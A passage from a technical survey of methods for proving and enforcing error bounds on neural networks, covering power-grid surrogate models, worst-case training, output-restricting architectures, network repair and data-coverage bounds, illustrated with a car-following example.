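All the worst cases fell by about 60% or more. But on the 118-bus grid, the average generator violation on the test set rose from 0.66 to 3.01 MW. An engineer who compared the two networks only by this average would have chosen the one with the larger worst case. The added rules also nearly tripled the training time, and the greatest distance from the optimal output on the 118-bus grid was still 306% of a generator's range, down from 542%.

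### Looser bounds for AC power flow

Real grids run on alternating current (AC), and the full AC equations are non-linear, which makes tight bounds much harder to compute. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) studied grids with 57 to 793 buses. It compared ordinary neural networks with ones whose training also penalised limits computed by bound propagation. All the neural networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 units each.

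One design, a power network, predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional solver works out the rest of the grid's state. The other, a voltage network, predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas give all the other quantities. The voltage networks were at least 6,780 times faster than solving the full problem, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power networks.

After training, Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to search for the smallest upper bound on violations that they could prove, with a time limit of 100 seconds for the smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones. The table shows how far the voltage networks' predictions exceeded generators' power limits, in per unit, where one unit of power is usually 100 MW.

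| Buses | Ordinary: largest in 5,000 tests | Ordinary: proved limit | Bound-trained: largest in 5,000 tests | Bound-trained: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

If one unit is the usual 100 MW, the limit of 3,820 would be 382,000 MW, or 29 times the grid's nominal demand. Giraud and colleagues attribute such large figures mainly to the time limit and loose bounds. Some of the excess could still be real error, because the formulas can magnify small errors. On lines with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01 can produce a current error of about 50 units.

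The new training sharply reduced the proved limits, but not the largest violations found in testing. On the 57-bus grid, the ordinary network's true worst violation lies between 0.10, the largest found in testing, and 68.89, the proved limit. For the bound-trained network, the range is 0.30 to 0.73. The new training clearly made the network easier to verify, but these figures do not show whether it also reduced the true worst violation.

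On the 57-bus grid, the proof shows that the bound-trained voltage network never overloads a line anywhere in the region. On the 793-bus grid, the proved limit on voltage violations fell from 53 to 0.35, which is still large for a grid whose normal voltage is about 1.

Shrinking the demand region helped separate real errors from looseness in the bounds. For the bound-trained power networks, almost all the proved violations fell close to zero, with at most 5% of the original value remaining. For the voltage networks, the proved limits stayed large even in very small regions. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear formulas between the predicted voltages and the final quantities, which the verifier can bound only loosely.

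### Real errors behind the loose bounds

A search for inputs with large errors can show how much of the gap reflects real errors, because the model actually makes every error the search finds. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, ran such a search on a network with about 7.5 million parameters that predicts AC power flow on a 14-bus grid. The network's mean squared error was at most 0.0004 on every one of its 48,600 training points. On the inputs Parker found, the mean squared error averaged 0.7 and reached 5.7, about 14,000 times the training maximum.

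Parker also looked for the smallest change to a training point that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage when the true voltage was dangerous. In 64 of 90 attempts, the solver found an input with a predicted voltage of at least 0.94 and a true voltage of 0.90 or less. Most of these inputs differed from the training point in at most two values. In one case, changing a single voltage setting by 0.04 was enough.

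The changed settings were often close to their lower limits, so the worst inputs again lay near the edge of the permitted region, where Parker suggests adding more training data. The search kept electricity demand fixed, so larger errors probably exist.

### Checking each prediction instead

A network's worst error may be far larger than its error on most inputs, so rejecting the network because of that worst error could waste a useful model. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) argue in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* that using verification to screen networks leads to "overly pessimistic conclusions". They cite earlier work on networks whose plans cost less than 1% above the optimum on average, but more than 100% above it in the worst case.

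One proposal is to check every prediction as it is made. One network predicts a generation plan, and another predicts values that give a guaranteed lower limit on the cost of any valid plan. If the plan costs 101 and the lower limit is 100, the plan is at most 1% more expensive than the best one. If the difference is too large, a conventional solver takes over. On a grid with 9,241 buses, the combined system was over 1,000 times faster than the conventional solver while keeping the excess cost within 2%.

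This works because the plans satisfy the problem's constraints by construction and calculating the lower limit on cost takes little computation. The guarantee covers only the cost, so a plan can pass the check and still differ greatly from the optimal one. The fuel sensor has no equivalent check, because the engine controller has no independent limits on the true quantity of fuel.

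## How can a model be built so that the bound holds?

Retraining a model that fails verification may not fix it, because ordinary training reduces the average error and may leave the worst error unchanged. More direct methods train on the worst case, restrict the model's structure so that it cannot violate the bound, or solve for weights that satisfy it. Most of these methods guarantee only a bound on the output. An error bound is harder to build in because the method needs the reference function as well as the region.

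### Training on the largest error

Bemporad's training method needs a reference function f that the engineer can evaluate at any input, such as a physical formula or a slow controller. It uses minimax regression, which looks for the model g that minimizes the largest error |g(x) − f(x)| over the region.

Finding the largest error over infinitely many inputs at every training step would take too long, so the method uses a finite list of sample points. The maximum is also awkward to minimise, because it depends on one point at a time and its slope changes abruptly when another point becomes the worst. Bemporad therefore replaces it with a smooth formula,

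(1/γ) · log Σ (e^(γ(f(x) − g(x))) + e^(γ(g(x) − f(x)))),

where the sum runs over the sample points and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The exponentials make the largest error dominate the sum, and the logarithm converts the total back into roughly that error. For three points with errors of 0, 1 and 2 metres, the formula gives 2.53 metres when γ = 1 and 2.000005 metres when γ = 10.

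The training then runs in a loop:

1. Choose some initial inputs and compute their correct answers.
2. Train the model on the smooth loss.
3. Search the whole region for the input with the largest error.
4. Add that input and its correct answer to the training data.
5. Return to step 2, unless the largest error is below the chosen limit or the computing budget has run out.

The largest error can rise from one round to the next, so the method keeps the best model so far. In the car-following example, the search would find the point (0, 30), where the model outputs 58 metres, and add it to the data with the correct answer of 60. If the retrained model fitted that point by raising its outputs everywhere, the largest error would then be at a different point, which the next round would add.

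Bemporad's largest test used a network to approximate a controller with four inputs. The same network trained without the loop had a much larger worst-case error, even with 50 times as much data.

| Training | Samples | Time | Mean squared error | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100,000 random | 126 s | 0.00092 | 0.419 |
| Smooth worst-case loss | 100,000 random | 130 s | 0.00025 | 0.309 |
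| Smooth worst-case loss with the loop | 1,000 initial, 1,000 added | 3,592 s | 0.00014 | 0.044 |

Changing the loss alone cut the largest error by only about a quarter. One likely reason is that γ was 10. At that value, a point with an error of 0.3 adds about 20 to a sum of more than 200,000, which barely affects the loss. The network trained on squared error also had the highest mean squared error of the three, which suggests that some of the difference comes from how well each run converged.

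The loop does not always produce a useful bound. When Bemporad fitted a small network to the motion of a pendulum, the largest error was 0.078 for one of the two predicted quantities and 3.17 for the other.

A single bound for the whole region can be looser than necessary, so Bemporad also fits a second function, an envelope, to the errors. Multiplying the envelope by the largest ratio of error to envelope makes it cover every error in the region. Suppose the envelope for the car-following model were 0.1 + 0.05·max(0, s − 40), with s = 2v − d as before. The ratio is largest at s = 60, where the error is 2 metres and the envelope is 1.1 metres, giving a ratio of about 1.82. The scaled envelope is then 0.18 metres where s is at most 40 and rises to 2 metres at s = 60.

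All these bounds depend on the search in step 3 finding the true maximum. Bemporad uses an optimiser called DIRECT, which divides the region into smaller and smaller boxes and evaluates the error at one point in each. When it stops, it returns the largest error it has found, without proving that no larger one exists. Bemporad acknowledges that the approach "heavily relies" on the optimiser and that the search becomes the main bottleneck as the number of inputs grows. The figure of 0.044 therefore comes from a very thorough test, and an engineer who needed a verified bound would still have to run a sound verifier on the finished model.

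### Training on proved bounds

Building the training loss from proved bounds removes the need for a separate proof. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, divide the region into cells and use interval arithmetic to bound the network's output over each cell. The loss adds up the amounts by which these bounds break the required limits. Training can reduce this sum directly, and once it reaches zero, the limits hold at every point in the region.

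Kong and colleagues use the method to train certificates for systems subject to random disturbances. A certificate is a network V that assigns a number to each state. This number must never be negative, must be at most 1 in the starting states and at least β in the unsafe states, and must fall on average as the system moves towards its goal. If these conditions hold, the system reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 gives 95%. The conditions limit V's output and its average rate of change, and involve no reference function.

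The same kind of loss could limit an error if it used Tiler's subtraction rule, but the cells would then have to be small.

The number of cells limits the method to problems with few inputs. The table gives the results for one family of test systems.

| Inputs | Cells | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

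The program already keeps these figures down by splitting only the cells with the largest violations and merging neighbouring cells that comfortably meet the limits. For ten inputs, Kong and colleagues switched to a million random samples. They obtained a certificate in 94 seconds, but its conditions could fail on up to 0.013% of the sampled distribution, with a one-in-a-billion risk that the true share was higher.

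The fuel-sensor and power-grid networks in the previous section were also trained using proved bounds, but only as a penalty, so their guarantees were the limits that a solver or verifier could prove after training.

Interval arithmetic can overstate the range of outputs. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) instead computes the exact set of outputs that the region can produce, called its reachable set, and trains the network to keep this set away from unsafe outputs. A verifier's yes-or-no result doesn't show how to adjust the network, so training uses a measure of how much the input region would have to shrink, or could grow, for the reachable set to just touch the unsafe outputs.

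Suppose a network outputs 2x for x between −1 and 1, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. The loss is 1 minus the factor by which the input region must be scaled for the reachable set to just touch the unsafe outputs. Here the factor is 0.75, so the loss is 0.25. If training lowers the slope to 1.4, the factor rises to about 1.07, the loss becomes negative and the network is safe. Finding the exact factor requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), whose solution often stays the same when the weights change slightly. Chung and Kousik therefore train on a linear relaxation and run a MILP every five steps to check whether the network is safe.

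Training took 0.08 seconds for a network with 10 hidden units and 48 seconds for one with 240. An earlier method took 27 minutes with 20 units and failed to finish with 30. Chung and Kousik also trained a small controller to keep a system inside a non-convex region in less than 13 seconds. But success depended heavily on the settings, and training did not reach a safe solution when the learning rate was too high.

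### Making the model affine on the region

If the model and the reference function are both affine on a polytope, the largest error lies at a corner, so checking the corners proves an error bound. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) forces a ReLU network to be affine on a chosen polytope. This works because the network is affine there if each unit's pre-activation has the same sign at every corner. A first-layer unit's pre-activation is affine in the input, so if it has the same sign at every corner, it keeps that sign throughout the polytope. The layer's output is then affine on the polytope, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

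The car-following model fails this condition on the critical triangle:

| Corner (d, v) | First unit: s | Second unit: s − 40 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −40 |
| (0, 30) | 60 | 20 |
| (60, 30) | 0 | −40 |

The first unit is never negative, so it can be treated as on everywhere. The second has mixed signs at the corners, so the model bends inside the triangle. POLICE finds the majority sign among the corners and shifts the unit's constant until no corner has the opposite sign. Two of the three corners are negative, so POLICE lowers the constant by 20, which changes the values to −60, 0 and −60. The second unit is now off throughout the triangle, so the model outputs s and the error is zero.

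This result depends on how the vote treats zeros. Balestriero and LeCun count a unit as on only if its value is above zero for at least half of the corners, although they call the choice arbitrary. The first unit is above zero at just one corner, so their rule would switch it off too, by lowering its constant by 60. The model would then output 0 throughout the triangle and be 60 metres too low at the most dangerous point. POLICE guarantees only that the model is affine in the triangle, which it still would be, so training has to find the right affine function.

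The model's shape can also be wrong for the task. The stopping distance v²/10 is curved, so every affine function is off by at least 11.25 metres somewhere between 0 and 30 metres per second.

POLICE applies the shifts at every training step, which made each step 1.4 to 6.6 times slower in Balestriero and LeCun's tests. After training, the shifts become part of the network's constants and add no computation in operation. The computation needed for the shifts during training grows in proportion to the number of corners of the region. A simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, has only 785 corners in 784 dimensions, but the number of corners of a box doubles with each added input.

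When the engineer already knows the correct affine formula for a polyhedron, the model can blend that formula with a network's output. Bemporad's controllers do this with a weight that equals 1 inside the polyhedron and falls towards 0 outside it. The formula is multiplied by the weight, the network's output is multiplied by one minus the weight, and the model outputs the sum. Inside the polyhedron, the network therefore has no influence and the error is exactly zero. The blend also avoids the jump in output that an abrupt switch from the formula to the network would cause.

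### Affine behaviour on several regions

POLICE handles only one region at a time. If two regions produce the same sign pattern, the network is affine on both and on everything between them. For example, an engineer may want a model of v²/10 to be affine from 0 to 10 metres per second and, separately, from 20 to 30. A different line for each range can keep the error as low as 1.25 metres, but if the ranges share a sign pattern, one line must fit both and the error is at least 10 metres.

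*mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) gives each region its own sign pattern, which requires more than shifting constants. Suppose a unit with input x and a positive weight w should be on from 0 to 1 and off from 2 to 3. Its constant would have to be at least 0 for the first range and at most −3w for the second, which is impossible. The method therefore changes the weights too. It chooses a sign for each unit in each region by a vote or an average over the corners, then solves a small optimisation problem in each layer to find the smallest changes that produce those signs.

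One test of the method used a network that approximates sin(x), with a fixed output required on one interval and an output of at most −0.5 on another. The measured violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008 but did not reach zero, because the method makes only the affine shape exact and uses a penalty to enforce the output values. In the main examples, enforcement lengthened training by 5% to 25%. The computation needed for each enforcement step rises quickly with the depth and width of the network.

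### Restricting the output

*Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) combines several models so that the output always obeys a rule of the form "if the input is in this region, the output must be in that set". In the car-following example, the rule could be that the output must be at least 10 metres when the cars are within one second of colliding and closing at 10 metres per second or more. One model would be unrestricted, and the other would output 10 + max(0, z), where z comes from a network, so that its output could never be below 10.

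The combined output is a weighted average of the two models' outputs. The unrestricted model's weight is 0 inside the region and grows towards 1 with distance from it. If that weight is 0.3 at some point outside the region, and the unrestricted model outputs 4 metres while the restricted one outputs 12, the result is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12 = 9.6 metres. The rule holds whatever the networks' parameters are, even before training.

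The set of permitted outputs must be convex, because an average of permitted outputs has to be permitted too. A rule allowing either 0 or at least 10 would fail, since the average of 0 and 10 is 5, which the rule forbids. When regions overlap, each combination of regions needs its own restricted model, so ten rules could require 1,024 models. Mell and colleagues expect most combinations to be empty in practice.

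One test of the method used a simplified collision-avoidance system that tells aircraft to climb or descend. The system must never give advice after which no later advice could prevent a near collision. Ordinary networks broke this rule on 0.22% and 0.20% of inputs in the two data sets, and the safe predictors never did. Accuracy fell from 96.87% to 96.69% in one data set and rose from 93.89% to 94.78% in the other, so the guarantee caused almost no loss of accuracy here.

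HardNet, which Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, describe and use, corrects the output after the network has computed it. The constraints have the form

b₁(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ b₂(x),

where y is the list of outputs and each row of A(x) gives one weighted sum of them to keep within limits. The final layer replaces y with

y + A⁺[ReLU(b₁ − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − b₂)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

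The first ReLU measures how far each sum falls below its lower limit, and the second measures how far it exceeds its upper limit. A⁺ converts these amounts into changes to the outputs. If every constraint already holds, both ReLUs are zero and the outputs stay the same. The network is also trained with this layer in place.

The formula requires A to have full row rank, so no row can be a linear combination of the others, and A cannot have more rows than the model has outputs. A model with two outputs could not use the formula to enforce y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 10 together, because the third row is the sum of the first two and AAᵀ therefore has no inverse.

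HardNet's limits can vary with the input, so it can enforce an error bound when the reference function f is easy to compute. With limits of f − 1 and f + 1, it would raise the car-following model's output at (0, 30) from 58 metres to 59. But the car would have to calculate f while driving, and could use that exact value instead of the model's output. The layer is more useful when a formula gives limits on f but not its exact value.

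### Solving for the weights

*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) uses a logic solver to set the weights of a network's last layer. This layer produces all of the network's outputs and only computes weighted sums, which such solvers can handle. Interval arithmetic gives the range of values that can enter the layer. Any inputs that the rule mentions also go straight to the last layer, so the solver can handle conditions on them.

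At each step, the solver searches near the current last-layer weights for new ones that satisfy the rule over the whole range and bring as many predictions as possible close to their training labels. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, then updates the earlier layers. This update can break the guarantee by changing the values that enter the last layer, so DeepSaDe keeps only networks saved after the solver runs and before the update.

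The table compares DeepSaDe with networks that had no guarantee. The digit network was trained normally, and the other four were trained with a penalty for breaking the rule. DeepSaDe satisfied the rule in every case.

| Task and rule | Rule satisfied without guarantee | Performance without guarantee | Performance of DeepSaDe | Training time: without guarantee, DeepSaDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses: limits set by income | 93.5% | squared error 30.5 | squared error 38.4 | 4 minutes, 28 hours |
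| Loans: refuse certain applicants | 100% | 80.2% correct | 80.0% correct | 45 seconds, 7 minutes |
| Music genre: the Beatles are rock or pop | 99.97% | 82.5% correct | 80.1% correct | 2 minutes, 110 minutes |
| Four handwritten digits: sum above 10 | 88.0% | 23.9% correct | 6.6% correct | 54 minutes, 63 hours |
| Sushi preferences: a consistent ranking | 100% | 4.1% correct | 11.1% correct | 5 minutes, 5 hours |

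The loan network without a guarantee obeyed its rule on every data point, but a verifier still found a violation nearby for 0.2% of the points. For household expenses, the share was 97%. Goyal and colleagues argue that a long training time is acceptable when safety depends on the rule. The loss of accuracy on the digits is harder to accept, because the network got all four right in only one case out of 15.

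### Repairing a trained model

Repair changes a trained network as little as possible to avoid retraining it. This is difficult for a ReLU network because its weights determine both where each unit switches on and the output on each linear piece. Changing one weight can therefore shift the boundaries between pieces as well as change the outputs.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) make a second copy of the network's weights. The original weights still determine which units are on, and the copy computes the output. Changing one layer of the copy therefore leaves the network's linear pieces where they are, and the output at any fixed input changes linearly with that layer's weights.

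The output is affine on each piece, so if it meets the limits at the corners of the pieces inside the polytope, it meets them at every input in the polytope. There are finitely many corners, so a linear program can find the smallest change to the layer that meets the limits at all of them, or prove that no change to that layer can.

The same calculation can limit the error if the reference is affine on each piece. The car-following model's key points lie at s = 0, 40 and 60, and its output layer has weights of 1 and −0.1. Raising the first weight by 1/60 is the smallest total change that reduces the worst error from 2 metres to 1.

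| s | Error before repair (m) | Error after repair (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.67 too high |
| 60 | 2 too low | 1 too low |

The repair introduces errors where the model used to be exact, and the average error over the triangle rises from 0.074 to 0.29 metres. A small change to the weights can affect the output over a wide area. Changing the second weight from −0.1 to −0.05 would also reduce the worst error to 1 metre and would keep the model exact where it already was, but this change is three times as large as the repair, so it isn't the linear program's solution.

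Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the ACAS Xu network that violated property 8. Computing the linear pieces of a network of this size is practical only in one or two dimensions, so they repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional region, which took 21 seconds in total. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices and made none of 5,466 correct answers wrong. The network still violated the property at the other 290 counterexamples, so the property did not hold over the whole region. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the faulty inputs, had not finished after 78 minutes and made 650 correct answers wrong.

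In another test, they repaired a network that reads handwritten digits so that it would recognise 100 chosen images under any amount of fog from none to a set maximum. Repairing one layer took 11 minutes and raised accuracy on other foggy images by 43 percentage points, while accuracy on clear images fell by 2.4 points. Fine-tuning the best comparison network took under two seconds, and it gained 60 points on foggy images and lost 3.2 on clear ones, but it had no guarantee for amounts of fog between those sampled.

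### Permitted outputs can still be wrong

| Method | Source | What it limits | Basis of the guarantee | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax training | Bemporad | Error | Search for the worst input, without proof | 28 times the training time in one test |
| Bound-based training | Kong and colleagues | Output | Loss of zero over all cells | About five inputs at most |
| Reachable-set training | Chung and Kousik | Output | MILP check | Tested up to 240 units |
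| POLICE | Balestriero and LeCun | Shape on one region | Same signs at all corners | Number of corners |
| mPOLICE | Ataei and colleagues | Shape on several regions | A separate sign pattern for each region | Cost rises quickly with depth |
| Safe predictors | Mell and colleagues | Output | Average of permitted outputs | Convex output sets |
| HardNet | Bae and colleagues | Output, or error if f is available | Correction of every output | Full row rank |
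| DeepSaDe | Goyal and colleagues | Output | Solver sets the last layer | 10 to 500 times the training time |
| Polytope repair | Sotoudeh and Thakur | Output, or error if f is affine on each piece | Linear program over key points | One or two dimensions |

An output forced into a permitted range can still be wrong. Chung and Kousik point out that a network can avoid all unsafe outputs if its last-layer weights are set to zero, so that it always gives the same safe answer.

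Restricting a model's output to a range limits the error to the width of that range, but only if the range contains the correct answer. To guarantee an error of at most 1 metre this way, the engineer would need to know the correct answer to within about a metre beforehand. A range that excludes the correct answer can introduce error. For example, a cap of 50 metres would change a correct output of 60 metres to 50, an error of 10 metres.

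### Accuracy outside the region

A constraint on one region can reduce accuracy elsewhere because the same weights serve the whole input space. Suppose the car-following model had another unit, max(0, v − 20), to represent a change in behaviour above 20 metres per second. Its pre-activation at the triangle's corners would be −20, 10 and 10. POLICE would add 20 to the unit's constant, turning it into max(0, v), which is on at every speed. The model would then lose the bend at 20 metres per second for distant vehicles too, unless other units could replace it.

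In the sin(x) test, enforcing the two constraints raised the mean squared error outside the constrained intervals by 64%. Ataei and colleagues attribute this to the network's reduced flexibility. Safe predictors lose less accuracy because the unrestricted model increasingly determines the output farther from the constrained region, but the restricted model still affects the output near the boundary. An engineer can estimate the loss of accuracy with a test set from outside the region, and a larger network may recover some of it.

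## How does the critical region relate to the training data?

Engineers define the critical region based on the hazard, while most training data come from normal operation, so the region may contain many examples, a few or none. For example, a fleet of test cars could record thousands of hours of driving without ever closing at 30 metres per second on a vehicle a few metres ahead. The most dangerous corner of the car-following triangle would then contain no training examples.

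Verification against a known reference function needs no data from the region, but a model trained without such data will often fail the check.

Suppose that s = 2v − d is at most 40 in every training example. The car-following model fits them all exactly. It would also make no errors on a test set from the same driving, so the test wouldn't reveal the 2-metre error at d = 0 and v = 30. Ordinary training can easily produce such a fault because the unit max(0, s − 40) outputs zero in every example. Its weight of −0.1 therefore has no effect on the training loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. If that value had been −1, the training error would still be zero, but the worst error would be 20 metres.

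### How random samples miss a fault

Examples from the critical region reveal the fault only if they fall in the faulty part, which fills one ninth of the triangle. If an engineer picks 20 points uniformly at random from the triangle, they all miss the faulty part with probability (8/9)^20, or about 9.5%. A second independent set of 20 would lower this to 0.9%. In general, N independent samples all miss an event of probability r with probability (1 − r)^N. But if the data come from driving in which s never exceeds 40, r is zero and no amount of such data will reveal the fault.

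*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) applied this formula to simulation programs that language models wrote from sampled data. In one experiment, the samples showed a cart moving along a track with a wall, and a program passed the test if it reproduced the sampled movements. In one-dimensional systems like this one, whenever the samples contained no collision, the resulting program passed but left out the wall. A planner that relied on such a program drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because the program predicted a large reward on the far side.

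Only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell in the part of the input space where the acceptance test could provably have caught the error. So a system that acts on its model's predictions can end up mostly at inputs that the test data barely covered.

### What examples alone can prove

When labelled examples are the only reference, they can still prove an error bound if the engineer knows how fast the model and the correct answer can change between them. Let L_f and L_g be Lipschitz constants of f and g, so that moving the input by a distance of 1 changes f by at most L_f and g by at most L_g. For any input x and any example xᵢ,

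|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f(x)|.

The middle term is the model's error at the example. The other two are at most L_g and L_f times the distance between x and xᵢ, so

error at x ≤ error at xᵢ + (L_f + L_g) · distance from x to xᵢ.

In the car-following example, s changes by at most √5 per unit of distance in the plane of gaps and speeds, so both f and g have a Lipschitz constant of √5. The closest point to (0, 30) with s ≤ 40 is (4, 22), which is 8.94 away. If the data include that point, where the error is zero, the bound at (0, 30) is 2√5 × 8.94 = 40 metres, while the true error is 2 metres. The bound is loose because it allows for f rising at its full rate while g falls at its full rate, but the two actually rise almost together.

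*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g. In the example this constant is 0.1√5, about 0.22, and the bound at (0, 30) falls to exactly 2 metres. But the constant is hard to find. The error is zero at every example with s ≤ 40, so an estimate from those examples would also be zero and would give a false bound of 0 metres.

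Knuth and colleagues therefore sample pairs of inputs from the whole domain where they want the bound to hold. They calculate how steeply the error changes between the inputs in each pair, keep the steepest value from each batch and fit a probability distribution with a finite upper limit to these values. They use the fitted limit plus a safety margin as their estimate of the constant. This estimate is at least as large as the true constant with a user-chosen probability, but that probability is exact only as the number of pairs per batch approaches infinity. Their planner needs three such constants, so 95% confidence in each gives an overall confidence of about 86%.

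A more distant training example can give a lower error bound than the nearest one. If the error's Lipschitz constant is 1, an example at distance 1 with an error of 3 gives a bound of 4, while one at distance 2 with no error gives a bound of 2. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) therefore takes the lowest bound over all the examples. If labels may be wrong by up to c, the bound in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) increases by c.

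### The covering radius

A bound for the whole region depends on the point farthest from the data. The covering radius ρ is the distance from that point to its nearest example, and it gives

worst error ≤ largest error at any example + (L_f + L_g) · ρ.

If examples fill the part of the triangle where s ≤ 40, the covering radius is 8.94 and the bound for the whole triangle is 40 metres. Even if the model has no error at any example, proving a bound of 2 metres this way requires a covering radius of at most 0.45, which takes about 2,250 examples on a square grid. A bound of 1 metre would take about 9,000. A verifier that has the formula for f can find the exact worst error from five corner points.

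The number of examples needed to cover the region grows very quickly with the number of inputs. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that a grid over n inputs with a spacing of 2ρ/√n has a covering radius of at most ρ. The table applies this rule to inputs that each range from 0 to 1, with ρ = 0.1. The last column is the volume of the region divided by the volume of a ball of radius 0.1, which is a lower bound on the number of examples needed in any arrangement.

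| Inputs | Examples on a grid | Lower limit for any arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |
| 3 | 729 | 239 |
| 5 | 248,832 | about 19,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 3.9 billion |

*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a general upper limit of (2D/ρ)^n on the number of examples, where D measures the size of the region, ρ is the covering radius, and n is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the covering radius multiplies this limit by 1,024.

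When the data cannot cover the region, an engineer can sometimes shrink the region to fit the data. Knuth and colleagues plan robot movements only within a trusted domain, the union of balls of equal radius around training examples. They leave out examples where the model's error is unusually large and keep planned movements far enough from the domain's edge that model error cannot carry the robot outside it. This works when the system can choose where to go. A car cannot always choose the gap in front of it, so it could still end up in a dangerous corner that had been removed from the region.

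### Why the reference's rate of change must be assumed

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so an engineer can calculate L_g from its steepest piece. For large networks, an upper bound on L_g is easier to compute. Training can also keep L_g below a chosen value.

Finite data cannot supply L_f in the same way, because the steepest slope between two examples gives only a lower bound on L_f. Suppose the correct answer in the car-following example rose four times as fast once s passed 40. The examples with s ≤ 40 would not change, so an engineer using them would still take L_f to be √5. The correct answer at (0, 30) would then be 120 metres, and the model's output of 58 would be wrong by 62 metres, well above the supposed bound of 40 metres.

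Physical knowledge, such as a limit on how quickly a vehicle can change speed, can sometimes justify a value for L_f. For some systems, no value exists. For example, when Aguilar Martín's cart hits the wall, its speed drops to zero instantly, so two almost identical starting positions can lead to very different results.

Where finite Lipschitz constants exist, a large error at one point must extend over some minimum distance around it. Aguilar Martín proves that if two functions with Lipschitz constants of at most L differ by η at some point, they differ by more than ε at every point of the region within a distance of (η − ε)/(2L) of that point. In the car-following example, the error of 2 metres at the corner must therefore stay above 1 metre for a distance of at least 0.22, so a dense enough set of examples will include a point where the error is that large.

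### A covering condition for unsafe regions

*Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a covering condition to learn which states of a robot are unsafe. Its method, SafeLink, trains a function B that should be negative in unsafe states. If B equals −0.5 at an unsafe example and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, it must stay negative everywhere within 0.25 of that example. Each unsafe example therefore has a ball around it in which B is guaranteed to be negative. If the covering radius of the unsafe examples is smaller than the radius of the smallest ball, the balls cover the whole unsafe region, and B is negative throughout it.

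This argument needs no Lipschitz constant for the reference, because the correct answer is "unsafe" everywhere in the region. It relies instead on an assumption about the covering radius, which Hu and colleagues measure over the real unsafe region. The condition is therefore useful only when someone knows the radius or an upper limit on it. The examples alone are not enough to determine either, because they may miss part of the unsafe region.

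In a simulated test, a two-jointed robot arm had to reach a target without hitting a pile of boxes. Hu and colleagues trained B on 5,792 labelled positions and varied the penalty for classifying an unsafe position as safe. With equal penalties for both kinds of mistake, B misclassified 77 unsafe positions as safe and 82 safe ones as unsafe. Raising the penalty to 6.92 removed all the dangerous mistakes on these examples but increased the false alarms to 387. The pile grew on three occasions. Each time, new examples changed B and its Lipschitz constant, so the covering condition had to be checked again.

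### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often trust a model more when it interpolates between its training examples than when it extrapolates beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a common definition, under which a model interpolates at inputs inside the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex set that contains every example) and extrapolates at inputs outside it. The hull of a finite data set is a polytope, so linear inequalities describe it exactly.

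If the car-following data fill the part of the triangle where s ≤ 40, that part is also their convex hull. The model is correct inside the hull and wrong outside it, as is usually expected.

But a model can still be inaccurate inside the hull. Three examples at the triangle's corners have the entire critical region as their hull, and a model could match all three and still be badly wrong in the middle. The midpoint of the longest side is 33.5 from the nearest corner, so with Lipschitz constants of √5, the examples guarantee only that the error there is at most 150 metres. A model can also be accurate outside the hull. If it had learned the exact formula max(0, s) from examples with s ≤ 40, it would be right everywhere.

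The hull becomes even less informative as the number of inputs grows. A point lies outside it if any one of its values is higher or lower than in all the examples. With 1,000 random examples of 1,000 independent inputs, a new point drawn from the same distribution has at least one such value about 86% of the time. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue that with more than 100 inputs, new data almost never fall inside the hull, and they question whether the definition is a good indicator of how well a model will perform. When there are more inputs than examples, the hull is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing it "ultimately useless".

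### ReLU networks far from their data

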